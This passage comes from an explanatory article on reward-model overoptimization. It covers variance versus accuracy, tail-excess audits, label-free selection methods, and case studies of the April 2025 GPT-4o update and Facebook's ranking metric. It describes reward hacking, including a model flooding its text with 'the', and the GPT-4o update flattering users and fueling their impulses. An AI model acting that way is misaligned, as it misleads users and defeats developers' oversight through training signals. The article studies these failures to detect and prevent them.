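where the variance is over the initial policy's responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts. The bound applies to true value as well as the proxy score. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum training time is ten times longer. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer to raise true value than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, provided the inaccurate one gives a single good output a much higher score than everything else.

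The earlier formula for the gain from a small step of policy training, β · Cov(R, S), leads to a similar conclusion, since it equals

β · ρ · (standard deviation of R) · (standard deviation of S).

A proxy with a lower correlation can therefore produce faster gains if its scores vary more. The earlier proxy S = R²⁰ ranks perfectly, but its scores are bunched together. With R uniform between 0 and 1, the covariance of S with the true value R is 0.022, compared with 0.083 when R itself is the proxy, so the first step of training gains only about a quarter as much.

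Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing them, because multiplying every score by a constant greater than one would raise the variance without making a reward model more informative. The policy they trained was Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the gold model was a strong reward model called ArmoRM. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. A sixth proxy was the gold model with its scores squeezed closer together but kept in the same order, so its accuracy was perfect. The table omits two of the five mixtures.

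| Reward model | Score variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed gold model raised true value much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the proxies raised the gold score faster than training on the gold model itself. After one pass, the increase in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with score variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest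 correlation, 0.94, as expected if the gain depends on both ρ and the spread of the scores. The negative correlations are partly due to the study's design, because there were only six reward models and one of them combined perfect accuracy with the lowest variance.

The proxies' advantage was temporary. With longer training, the gold score leveled off sooner under the proxies than under the gold model, and it sometimes fell. Proxies that were accurate on the dataset's responses but not on the policy's own were the most likely to cause this drop. An ordinary benchmark measures the first kind of accuracy, since its responses come from other models.

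Score variance also depends on the policy. If a reward model gives one excellent output a high score and every other output the same low score, a policy that sometimes produces the excellent output can learn from it quickly, but one that almost never does will get identical scores almost every time and learn very little. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models. The reward model that raised the gold score most varied by language model, so no single ranking of the reward models could have been right for all of them.

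### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Accuracy also counts every misranked pair equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) classify errors by how they affect the growth of true value during policy gradient training, and find that some errors speed up that growth.

One of their simulations has a best output worth 1, a mediocre output worth 0.8 and three bad outputs worth −1 each. In one version, the initial policy gives the best output with a probability of 5 percent, the mediocre one with 50 percent and the bad ones with 45 percent in total. The average true value is then 0. If the proxy is exactly right, the weights of the best and mediocre outputs initially grow at rates of

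- best: 0.05 × (1 − 0) = 0.05
- mediocre: 0.50 × (0.8 − 0) = 0.40.

The mediocre output gains weight eight times as fast because the policy produces it ten times as often. Soon the policy produces almost nothing else, and progress toward the best output stalls. If the proxy instead wrongly scores the mediocre output −1, the average score falls to −0.9, and the rates become 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 for the best output and 0.50 × (−0.1) = −0.05 for the mediocre one. The policy then moves straight to the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by scoring the mediocre output correctly can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

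Their other categories follow from the same formula:

- A wrong score is usually harmless if it is below the policy's average score, because training makes that output less likely anyway. The exception is an output that is actually among the best.
- A wrong score is also harmless if the policy almost never produces the output.
- A high score for a bad output can lead to reward hacking. A middling score for a common bad output can stall training, just as a mediocre output does.

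A rare error can be harmless early in training and decisive later, so the second kind of harmless error is consistent with the example in which one defective output in a thousand ruined the policy under strong optimization. The theorem's guarantee covers only a limited amount of training, and the initial probability it allows for the affected outputs shrinks exponentially with training time. In the simplest setting, with an error of size 1 and one unit of training time, the theorem guarantees that the error shifts at most 10 percent of the policy's probability only if the affected outputs start out rarer than about one in 110,000. For two units of time, the limit is about four in ten billion.

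The classification also applies to rewards that a program can check. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting with a verb and using words in alphabetical order. When each constraint earned half credit, the model could learn the easy one and then stop improving. Rewarding only complete success sometimes let it learn both, although in one setting about half of the runs then learned neither.

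### Accuracy and training gains in 2026

Shang and colleagues used these ideas to define harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a misranking if every worse response scores below the policy's average for that prompt. They tested it on four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, each trained with 13 reward models, and again used ArmoRM as the gold model. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold score better than ordinary accuracy, but its rank correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4.

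Shang and colleagues report a negative correlation between accuracy on RewardBench 2 and training gains. In their published figures, the rank correlations are −0.24, −0.40 and −0.89 for three of the language models and 0.18 for the fourth. They used the benchmark's prompts and responses, excluding questions with several right answers, but replaced its labels with the preferences of ArmoRM, the gold model, so the negative result isn't due to disagreement between the two. The benchmark's prompts and responses differed from those in training, and accuracy on the training prompts predicted gains better.

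A negative correlation between reward-model accuracy and training gains doesn't show that accurate reward models are more prone to overoptimization. The gains came from two passes through the training prompts with a KL penalty, and most of the reward models raised true value by fairly similar amounts. Much of the ranking by gain may reflect how quickly each reward model improved the policy.

### Weak signals and overoptimization

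High accuracy can thus hide two problems from a developer. The reward model may overrate some of the outputs it scores highest, which leads to overoptimization. It may also give a weak signal because its scores differ too little among the outputs that the policy actually produces. A weak signal wastes computing power but leaves true value close to where it started.

Longer training, larger score differences or a weaker KL penalty can help when the reward signal is weak, but they make overoptimization worse. The proxy score partly indicates which problem is present, since it hardly rises when the signal is weak. A fast rise is less informative. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues with four public reward models, the least accurate model had the highest score variance and produced the largest increases in proxy score, without a correspondingly large gain in true value.

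Shang and colleagues' data also contain one failure that a weak signal can't explain. The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward correctly ranked 82.8 percent of the pairs from the training prompts, placing sixth of the 13.

| Language model trained with it | Change in gold score | Wins against the untrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.22 | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.95 | 1% |
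| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +0.28 | 63% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.97 | 19% |

The other 12 reward models raised the smaller Llama model's gold score by 0.35 to 0.46, while this one lowered it by about five times as much. A separate GPT judge decided the wins, so the collapse is unlikely to be only an error in the gold model. Yet the same reward model gave OLMo the largest gain of all 13. Shang and colleagues don't explain the difference, and without the proxy scores during training, it isn't certain that the collapse was overoptimization.

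This reward model's low score on RewardBench 2 was some warning. It got only 47 percent of the prompts right, the second-lowest result. But RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest result at 39 percent, raised the gold score of all four language models.

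## Audits of reward models at their highest scores

Best-of-n with a large n depends mostly on the outputs with the highest scores, so the obvious check is to measure how well the proxy agrees with true value among those outputs alone. Different ways of measuring this agreement can lead to opposite conclusions about the same proxy.

### Measures of agreement at the top

The upper-tail dependence coefficient is the standard statistical measure of whether two quantities reach their extremes together. Some share of the outputs in the top fraction q by proxy score are also in the top fraction q by true value. The coefficient is the limit of that share as q goes to zero.

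When true value and score are jointly normal, the tail dependence coefficient is zero at any correlation below 1. At a correlation of 0.9, about 54 percent of the outputs in the top 1 percent by score are also in the top 1 percent by true value. For the top one in a million, the share is about 26 percent, and it approaches zero as the cutoff tightens. Yet more selection on such a proxy always raises expected true value, because an output can miss the top one in a million and still be excellent. A tester who relied on the coefficient would therefore reject one of the safest kinds of proxy. The coefficient can also look acceptable when a proxy is dangerous. It is 0.5 if half of the highest-scoring outputs are the best available and the other half are disastrous. It has no clear meaning when every answer is either right or wrong.

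Gui and colleagues use a measure they call tail excess, the average true value among the highest-scored outputs minus the average over all outputs. With Q(u) as the average true value at score quantile u, the tail excess above quantile τ is

(1/(1 − τ)) · ∫ from τ to 1 of (Q(u) − E[R]) du.

A negative tail excess means that the top group is worse on average than the whole set. For jointly normal variables with a correlation of 0.9, the tail excess of the top 1 percent is 2.4 standard deviations.

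The result of an audit depends heavily on the width of the top group. In the example with one defective output in a thousand, the tail excess is +0.40 for the top 1 percent and −0.50 for the top 0.1 percent. A tester who looked only at the top 1 percent would see no problem, even though best-of-n falls below its starting level at n = 693. The group should be roughly the top 1/n of scores for the largest planned n.

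A simpler option is ranking accuracy restricted to pairs in which both outputs are good. The last measure, the Hill estimate, describes how heavy a tail is. It is calculated by dividing each of the k largest values in a sample by the (k+1)th largest, then averaging the logarithms of these ratios. If P(X > x) falls like x^(−ν), the result approaches 1/ν, so an estimate of 0.2 suggests a tail like x^(−5). The Hill estimate is easy to compute because it needs only the reward model's scores, but for the same reason it can't show whether the highest-scoring outputs are good.

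### Errors among the best outputs

The case for looking at the top is clearest in a theorem from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*. They take true value to be uniform between 0 and 1 and let the proxy put the outputs in a different order without changing the distribution of scores. A policy with weights e^(βS) then has an expected true value of

∫₀¹ Q(u) · β·e^(βu) / (e^β − 1) du.

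This is the best-of-n identity with an exponential weight in place of n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence from the base policy depends only on β, so any two such proxies can be compared at the same divergence. At β = 10, the divergence is 1.3 nats, and the top 10 percent of scores already carry 63 percent of the weight.

Zhang and colleagues plot this for two kinds of proxy. Proxies with "top c% wrong" rank the best c percent of outputs in reverse order and everything else correctly. The other kind reverses only the worst outputs. The table gives one case of each, calculated from the formula.

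| Proxy | Correlation with true value | True value at 1.3 nats | True value at 2.9 nats | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Top 10% reversed | 0.998 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Bottom 90% reversed | −0.46 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Under strong optimization, a proxy that correlates negatively with the true objective does better than one with a correlation of 0.998. At 1.3 nats, the proxy with the 0.998 correlation does better, so a proxy that is accurate only on the best outputs works poorly for a policy that rarely produces them.

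Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from errors among high-value outputs, and that ranking those outputs correctly is enough. The weights only partly support the first claim. Reversing the top 10 percent lowers true value only slightly, from a peak of about 0.93 to 0.90, because every output in that group is still better than the other 90 percent. The gains vanish completely only if the whole top half is reversed. The serious failures in earlier sections came from bad outputs with top scores, and the "top c% wrong" curves include no such errors unless c is large. A proxy has to keep terrible outputs from getting top scores as well as rank excellent outputs above good ones.

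Testing the idea requires examples of excellent outputs, which the base model seldom writes. Stronger models can supply them, but Zhang and colleagues found that adding 5,000 such responses to an ordinary reward model's training data didn't make it better at guiding the weaker policy. They instead used rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria written separately for each prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and a smaller version of GPT-4.1 checked the responses.

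The researchers refined each rubric by showing GPT-4.1 two responses and asking for criteria that would separate them. In one medical case, two strong responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the answer to call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the pairs labeled "good", and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote those labeled "great". For the last variant, several strong models wrote a more diverse set. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on each version of the rubrics and counted its wins against Qwen3-8B, the finished model built on the same base.

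| Rubrics | Accuracy on strong responses | Accuracy on weaker responses | Wins, general prompts | Wins, medical | Wins, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
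| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

(Ties count as errors, which is why some accuracies are below 50 percent.)

Great pairs helped more than good ones in every domain. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on a single refinement peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the diverse set did not decline until late in training, so better rubrics delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it.

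The table is weaker evidence that accuracy on strong responses caused the improvement. The rubrics that trained the best policy ranked second in accuracy on strong responses and first on weaker ones. Across the five versions, both kinds of accuracy have a rank correlation of 0.9 with wins. GPT-4.1 also judged the wins, so the experiment has the usual limits of a gold model. However, scores on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria from experts, also rose from 0.30 to 0.35.

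### The tails of two open reward models

According to theory, heavy-tailed errors are the dangerous kind, so it matters whether real reward models have them. Nobody can observe the errors directly, but the scores are easy to collect. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models that had done reasonably well on RewardBench. One was a model from the OpenAssistant project with 1.4 billion parameters, and the other was Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion.

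Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two reward models, Starling and a smaller one. They also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random text were close to normally distributed, and so were Starling's scores on the chatbot's responses. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, because they had a heavier tail than a normal distribution but the Hill estimate was about 0.20 only at the highest values and fluctuated elsewhere. Since no one deploys a policy that writes random tokens, Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the chatbot's responses and judged both models light-tailed.

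Because sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for inputs to Starling with unusually high scores. An optimizer would gain little from the inputs they found. A policy that produced the best of them 1 percent of the time would be 13 nats from the base model, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so they don't rule out a heavier tail somewhere.

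They also demonstrated the effect of a heavy tail by training a model with 1 billion parameters on an ordinary reward plus a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the", while holding the KL divergence near a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable, with a few more instances of "the" than usual. Later, the word dominated the responses and the proxy score passed one billion.

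Light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors, but not proof, because heavy tails in true value and error could in principle cancel when the two are added. If errors were both light-tailed and independent of true value, more optimization would keep helping, but Gao and colleagues found that gold scores eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors in real reward models depend on true value.

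For questions with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes that dependence as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Best-of-n succeeds when the right answer scores higher. Going from one draw to two helps exactly when a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time, so ranking accuracy determines whether success initially rises with n. At large n, the group with the thicker upper tail wins, as the wrong answers did in the earlier example with unequal normal errors. The pooled distribution of scores can look normal even when wrong answers dominate the highest scores.

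### Sixty-five reward models and tasks

Gui and colleagues carried out the most direct audit so far, using public data from the PPE benchmark. The data cover five tasks: competition math, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming (MBPP+). Each task has about 500 prompts, with 32 responses per prompt. Four language models from 2024 wrote the responses, and each response is labeled right or wrong. The audit covered 13 reward models on all five tasks, for a total of 65 model-task pairs.

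Each prompt had only 32 responses, so the tail was the top four, or 12.5 percent. Tail excess was positive in 59 pairs. The six negative pairs were all in programming.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Tail excess, in points | Best n | Correct answers lost by n = 32, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
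| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus shows the classic pattern of a statistically clear rise and fall. Any selection does harm with the bottom four models, which rank right and wrong programs less accurately than chance. The other two are barely better than chance. The contest that Yano and colleagues describe predicts this split, since the first extra draw can help only if ranking accuracy is above 50 percent. None of the six is therefore an example of a proxy that is good on average and fails at the top.

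Kwa and colleagues had found that Starling's scores appeared light-tailed, which suggested that it was safe to optimize, but here it lost 16.5 points with only 32 draws. Its scores on programs may be distributed differently from its scores on chat, but the result is still a reason not to infer safety from the shape of a score distribution. Nemotron also failed, despite having 340 billion parameters.

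The wrong programs with the highest scores were more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13 percent longer, more likely to parse without errors, and more likely to define the requested function and document it. They were less likely to contain repeated examples or tests. Gui and colleagues don't claim that any of these features caused the high scores.

The same reward model could be safe for one language model and harmful for another. Eurus had a tail excess of +13 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five reward models in the table also changed sign between language models. All six had a positive tail excess on the four tasks other than code, so a good result in math would not have shown that a reward model was safe for code.

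Gui and colleagues included a crude scorer that scores responses by length, as a check on the method. Its tail excess was negative on all five tasks. The audit can evidently detect a bad proxy outside programming, which makes the 59 positive results more believable. But the results cover only n up to 32 and reward models that are now at least two years old, so six in 65 isn't an estimate of how often current systems fail.

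### A format test on MATH-500

In a controlled experiment, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. Four reward models scored each answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The team repeated this with 1,319 grade-school problems, giving 16 combinations of reward model, problem set, and scoring with or without the question.

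One combination failed clearly. When Tulu-3 8B, the reward model built for the Tulu 3 project, was given only the answers to MATH-500, the best n fell from 64 to 4. By n = 256, the share of correct answers had dropped by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent interval: 3.2 to 8.8). Tail excess in the top 1 percent fell from +5.4 points to −3.1 points.

The missing question isn't a sufficient explanation, because removing it also moved the answer into the part of the chat format where the user's message belongs. Gui and colleagues therefore kept the normal format and replaced the question with a placeholder or a question from a different problem.

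| What Tulu saw | Ranking accuracy | Tail excess, top 1%, in points | Best n | Fall by n = 256, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 (not significant) |
| Placeholder and answer | 69.8% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 (not significant) |
| Wrong question and answer | 61.3% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 (not significant) |
| Answer alone | 58.1% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |

Tulu did nearly as well with the placeholder as with the real question, so the change of format probably contributed to the failure. A team could make a similar formatting mistake when connecting a reward model to a new system, and the model would still produce plausible scores.

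The last two rows also show the difference between ranking accuracy and tail excess more clearly than the 65 pairs do. Their accuracies differ by only 3 points, but their tail excesses have opposite signs. Another reward model, Skywork Qwen3-4B, had a higher accuracy (63.9 percent) with the wrong questions than Tulu did, but a lower tail excess (+0.5 points). These differences are small and come from a single set of answers, but they show that ranking accuracy doesn't determine tail excess.

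### Tail excess against ranking accuracy

A useful audit should predict where a cap on n will help. Gui and colleagues tested this by splitting the prompts for each of the 65 pairs into two halves. If tail excess was negative in one half, they capped n at the best value for that half. Otherwise they kept n = 32. They then measured the result on the other half and repeated the procedure with the halves swapped.

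Compared with always using n = 32, the caps raised the share of correct answers by an average of 0.85 percentage points over all 65 pairs and 9.2 points over the six with negative tail excess. Of those six gains, the four for Eurus, Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron were statistically clear. Soft best-of-n, using ranks instead of raw scores, gained almost as much, with 0.68 points over all pairs and 9.2 over the six. Its strength had also been tuned on labeled data.

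Of the 130 halves, nine had a cap that clearly helped on the other half, eight in programming and one in GPQA. Comparing how well three measures identified those nine gives the most direct evidence on the value of averages. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen half where a cap helped gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen half where it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision is stricter when the cases are this rare, and guessing gives about 0.07.

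| Measure | AUC | 95% interval | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 | 0.825 |
| Ranking accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 | 0.747 |
| Spread of the top scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 | 0.057 |

Tail excess and ranking accuracy don't differ significantly in AUC (difference 0.012, interval −0.003 to 0.042) or in average precision, where the interval for the difference also includes zero. Both were equally weak predictors of the size of the gain, with rank correlations of about 0.25. Gui and colleagues say their data don't support the claim that average ranking quality misses the problem in practice.

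This result supports the use of averages, but only narrowly. The accuracy in this comparison was measured on the same task and the same language models' responses as the outcome it had to predict. A public leaderboard score pools many tasks and other models' responses, and the earlier benchmark studies give little reason to trust it as much. Nine cases are also too few to establish that the two measures are equally good. Every failing reward model had poor average accuracy, so the data included no proxy with high average accuracy and a defect at the highest scores, which is the case that would distinguish the two measures. Gui and colleagues had produced such a proxy only in their simulations.

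What tail excess adds is information about which n is dangerous. The gain from one more draw is

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ u^n · (1 − u) dQ(u).

An extra draw changes the result only if it beats the current winner. The probability that all n earlier draws lie below quantile u is u^n, and the probability that the new one lies above it is 1 − u. Their product is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of going from 8 draws to 9 depends mainly on whether true value rises or falls with score near the 89th percentile. Ranking accuracy is not tied to a particular n in this way. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, the best n is the first at which another draw stops helping. For Tulu without the question, an exact calculation gives a best n of 3, which puts the peak near the 75th percentile, well below the highest scores.

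Stretching or compressing the score scale doesn't change tail excess. Gui and colleagues also list this as an advantage, but ranking accuracy has the same property.

### Why no finite sample certifies a larger n

An audit with 32 responses to a prompt can't reliably show how best-of-1,000 will perform, because a defect limited to a small enough fraction of the top-scoring responses barely affects the results at small n. Gui and colleagues prove that, for any tested limit K and any margin of error, another reward model could match the results within that margin up to n = K and still lose all its gains over random selection as n grows.

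For K = 32 and a margin of 1 percentage point, much smaller than the uncertainty of most of the results above, the defective slice can be one output in 3,200. Best-of-10,000 would return one of those outputs about 96 percent of the time. Gui and colleagues accordingly advise against extrapolating a rising curve past the number of responses tested.

Testing a larger n requires more responses per prompt, but not necessarily many more labels. A reward model can score 10,000 responses with little compute, and the true value of best-of-1,000 depends mostly on the top few dozen. People could check those responses, along with a small random sample to estimate the average. This is feasible for programs and math problems. For open-ended advice, the judges may be wrong about the strangest and most persuasive responses, and those errors would carry over into the measured tail excess.

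### Methods that need no labels

When true values are unavailable, a system has only the scores to go on. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use them to decide, prompt by prompt, how strongly to favor the highest. They rescale scores to run from 0 to 1 and apply a Hill estimate to the distance from the maximum. If r₁ is the highest of N scores, r₂ the second highest and so on, the estimate is

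κ = the average of log((1 − r_(K+1)) / (1 − r_i)) over the top K scores,

with K equal to √N. A large κ means that many responses crowd near the maximum, and a small κ means that high scores are rare. Hsu and colleagues call the first case heavy-tailed, which is not what the term means elsewhere in this field: their scores are bounded, so none can be extreme in the usual sense.

The estimate then sets an exponent α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median of κ over all prompts, and each response gets a weight of

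(1 + (α − 1) · S/λ)^(1/(α − 1)).

When κ is small, α is close to 1 and the weight is close to e^(S/λ), which strongly favors the highest-scoring responses. When κ is large, α approaches 2 and the weight rises only linearly with the score, as in the pessimistic method based on the chi-squared divergence. With λ = 0.1, a response that scores 1 is 148 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.5 under the exponential weight. The ratio falls to 2.9 at α = 1.5 and to 1.8 under the linear weight.

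The reasoning comes from an upper bound on regret that weighs the gain in score against a penalty for moving away from the base model. A cautious method will seldom pick responses with excellent scores when they are rare, while aggressive selection gains little and mostly adds risk when they are common. Hsu and colleagues tested this on math and multiple-choice questions with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 responses per prompt. Ordinary best-of-n often improved at first and then declined, and the linear method stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails typically reached a higher true value than the linear method and avoided the later decline seen with best-of-n.

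The method still has settings to tune, and Hsu and colleagues warn that the Hill estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 responses. Yano and colleagues propose a different rule that also avoids labels. They fit two normal distributions to the scores of a prompt's responses, assume that the one with the higher mean contains the right answers, and stop drawing near

n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²))

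if the wrong answers appear to have the wider spread. In the earlier example with unequal normal errors, where the means are 1 and 0 and the standard deviations 0.5 and 0.75, this gives about 3,000. The best right and wrong answers don't actually draw level on average until n is around 35,000, because the formula overstates how fast the maximum of normal draws grows. Here the error is on the cautious side.

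Both rules use only the scores, so no refinement can let them determine whether the highest-scoring outputs are good. Suppose that two reward models give the same set of scores to a prompt's responses, but one gives the top scores to right answers and the other to wrong ones. Any estimate that uses only the scores is identical for both models. Score spread did poorly in the audit, with an AUC of 0.355, which is consistent with this argument, although Gui and colleagues lacked the data to test Best-of-Tails itself. A method without labels can still select less aggressively where the scores look risky.

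## Observations of deployed and production AI systems

Companies rarely know the true value of what their deployed systems produce. They rely on ratings, clicks and test scores instead, and often learn that these were misleading only after users or employees notice harm. Two of the best-documented failures happened in ChatGPT and Facebook, which have enormous numbers of users. A third happened in a small training run that Google analyzed for a safety report.

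### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's April 29 post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

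OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This signal was reasonable to add because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and an answer that pleases someone today can serve them badly later. In its first post, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

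The second post, of May 2, attributes the sycophancy to a wider set of changes. The update also included changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that pass separate tests can fail in combination. By the formula from Shapira and colleagues, a small step of training changes a model's agreeableness in proportion to the covariance between agreeableness and the reward. When a developer adds reward signals together, their covariances with agreeableness also add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal contributes −1 and each of three changes acts like an extra signal contributing +0.4. The total is −0.6 with any one change and −0.2 with any two,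 so training makes the model less agreeable. With all three, the total is +0.2 and training makes the model more agreeable, which no test of a single change would have shown.

OpenAI did not publish the actual reward weights or an experiment that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

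### Why good test results did not stop the release

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model |
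| Expert testing | Staff talked to the model and judged its behavior | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No test for sycophancy |

Thumbs ratings were part of both the new reward signal and the A/B test, which tried the new model on a few real users, so the test was not an independent check on the reward signal. If training makes a model better at earning thumbs-ups, it will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. Gold-model experiments have the same weakness when the gold model shares the proxy's errors. A bigger A/B test would have measured more precisely how much users liked the model, but it still would not have measured whether the model was good for them.

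The experts' warning was vague. In the hands-on tests, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching emotional reliance, but none of this work had become part of the release process. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because a few testers had a bad feeling about it. It released the update based on users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision.

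This failure is better explained by an omitted value than by a rare defect like the one in the example with one defective output in a thousand. OpenAI describes a noticeable change in the model's general behavior, and a weekend of ordinary use was enough to reveal it. None of the release metrics measured whether the model was honest with users when honesty was unwelcome, and the new mix of signals then rewarded less honest answers. Auditing the highest-scored answers would have helped only if the labelers had been looking for sycophancy. With thumbs ratings as the labels, flattering answers would probably have passed.

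Neither post gives a correlation between thumbs ratings and any measure of users' long-term benefit. The closest statement is that the signal is "often useful". The episode shows that a proxy can look sound in several kinds of test and still fail, but it doesn't show how well this proxy tracked users' long-term benefit beforehand.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioral problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to release some updates to volunteers first. In the April post, OpenAI said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting and using feedback. Long-term satisfaction is probably closer to what the company wants, but it is slower to measure, and a satisfied user may still have received bad advice.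 Both posts were published within about a week of the release, so they describe what OpenAI planned but can't show whether it worked.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Years earlier, Facebook had used people's reactions as a proxy for their welfare in a ranking system rather than a chatbot. In late 2017, its users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. According to internal documents described in Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company responded by planning to rank the News Feed by a new metric called meaningful social interactions. The metric gave different numbers of points to different responses, such as likes and comments.

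Facebook introduced the points system in January 2018 with a much broader aim than increasing comments. According to Gizmodo, which examined leaked documents, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a way to favor personal connections over viral news and videos, and to put users' "happiness and health" first. The true objective, at least officially, was therefore well-being, and the points were a proxy for it.

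Facebook gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times as many points as likes, on the theory that they showed a stronger emotional response (Nieman Lab, 2021). All else being equal, a post with 21 angry reactions would outscore one with 100 likes.

In memos reviewed by The Wall Street Journal (2021), a team of Facebook data scientists wrote that the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects" on public content such as politics and news. The new algorithm gave heavy weight to reshared material, and researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. By the covariance argument, a ranking system that gives more weight to reshares also gives more reach to whatever is over-represented among them, even if nobody intended to promote it.

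The proxy left out several things that matter to readers, including whether a post was true and whether the response to it was friendly. As in the two-feature model, space at the top of a feed is limited, so a post that gains points by provoking people displaces another post.

The people who wrote the posts also adapted. Some European political parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform, according to the documents The Wall Street Journal obtained. Unlike best-of-n, a ranking system that publishers and politicians respond to changes the supply of posts it ranks. A correlation measured on posts from 2017 would have described what people wrote before they had a reason to chase the new points. The simulated recommender changed its users' tastes in a similar way.

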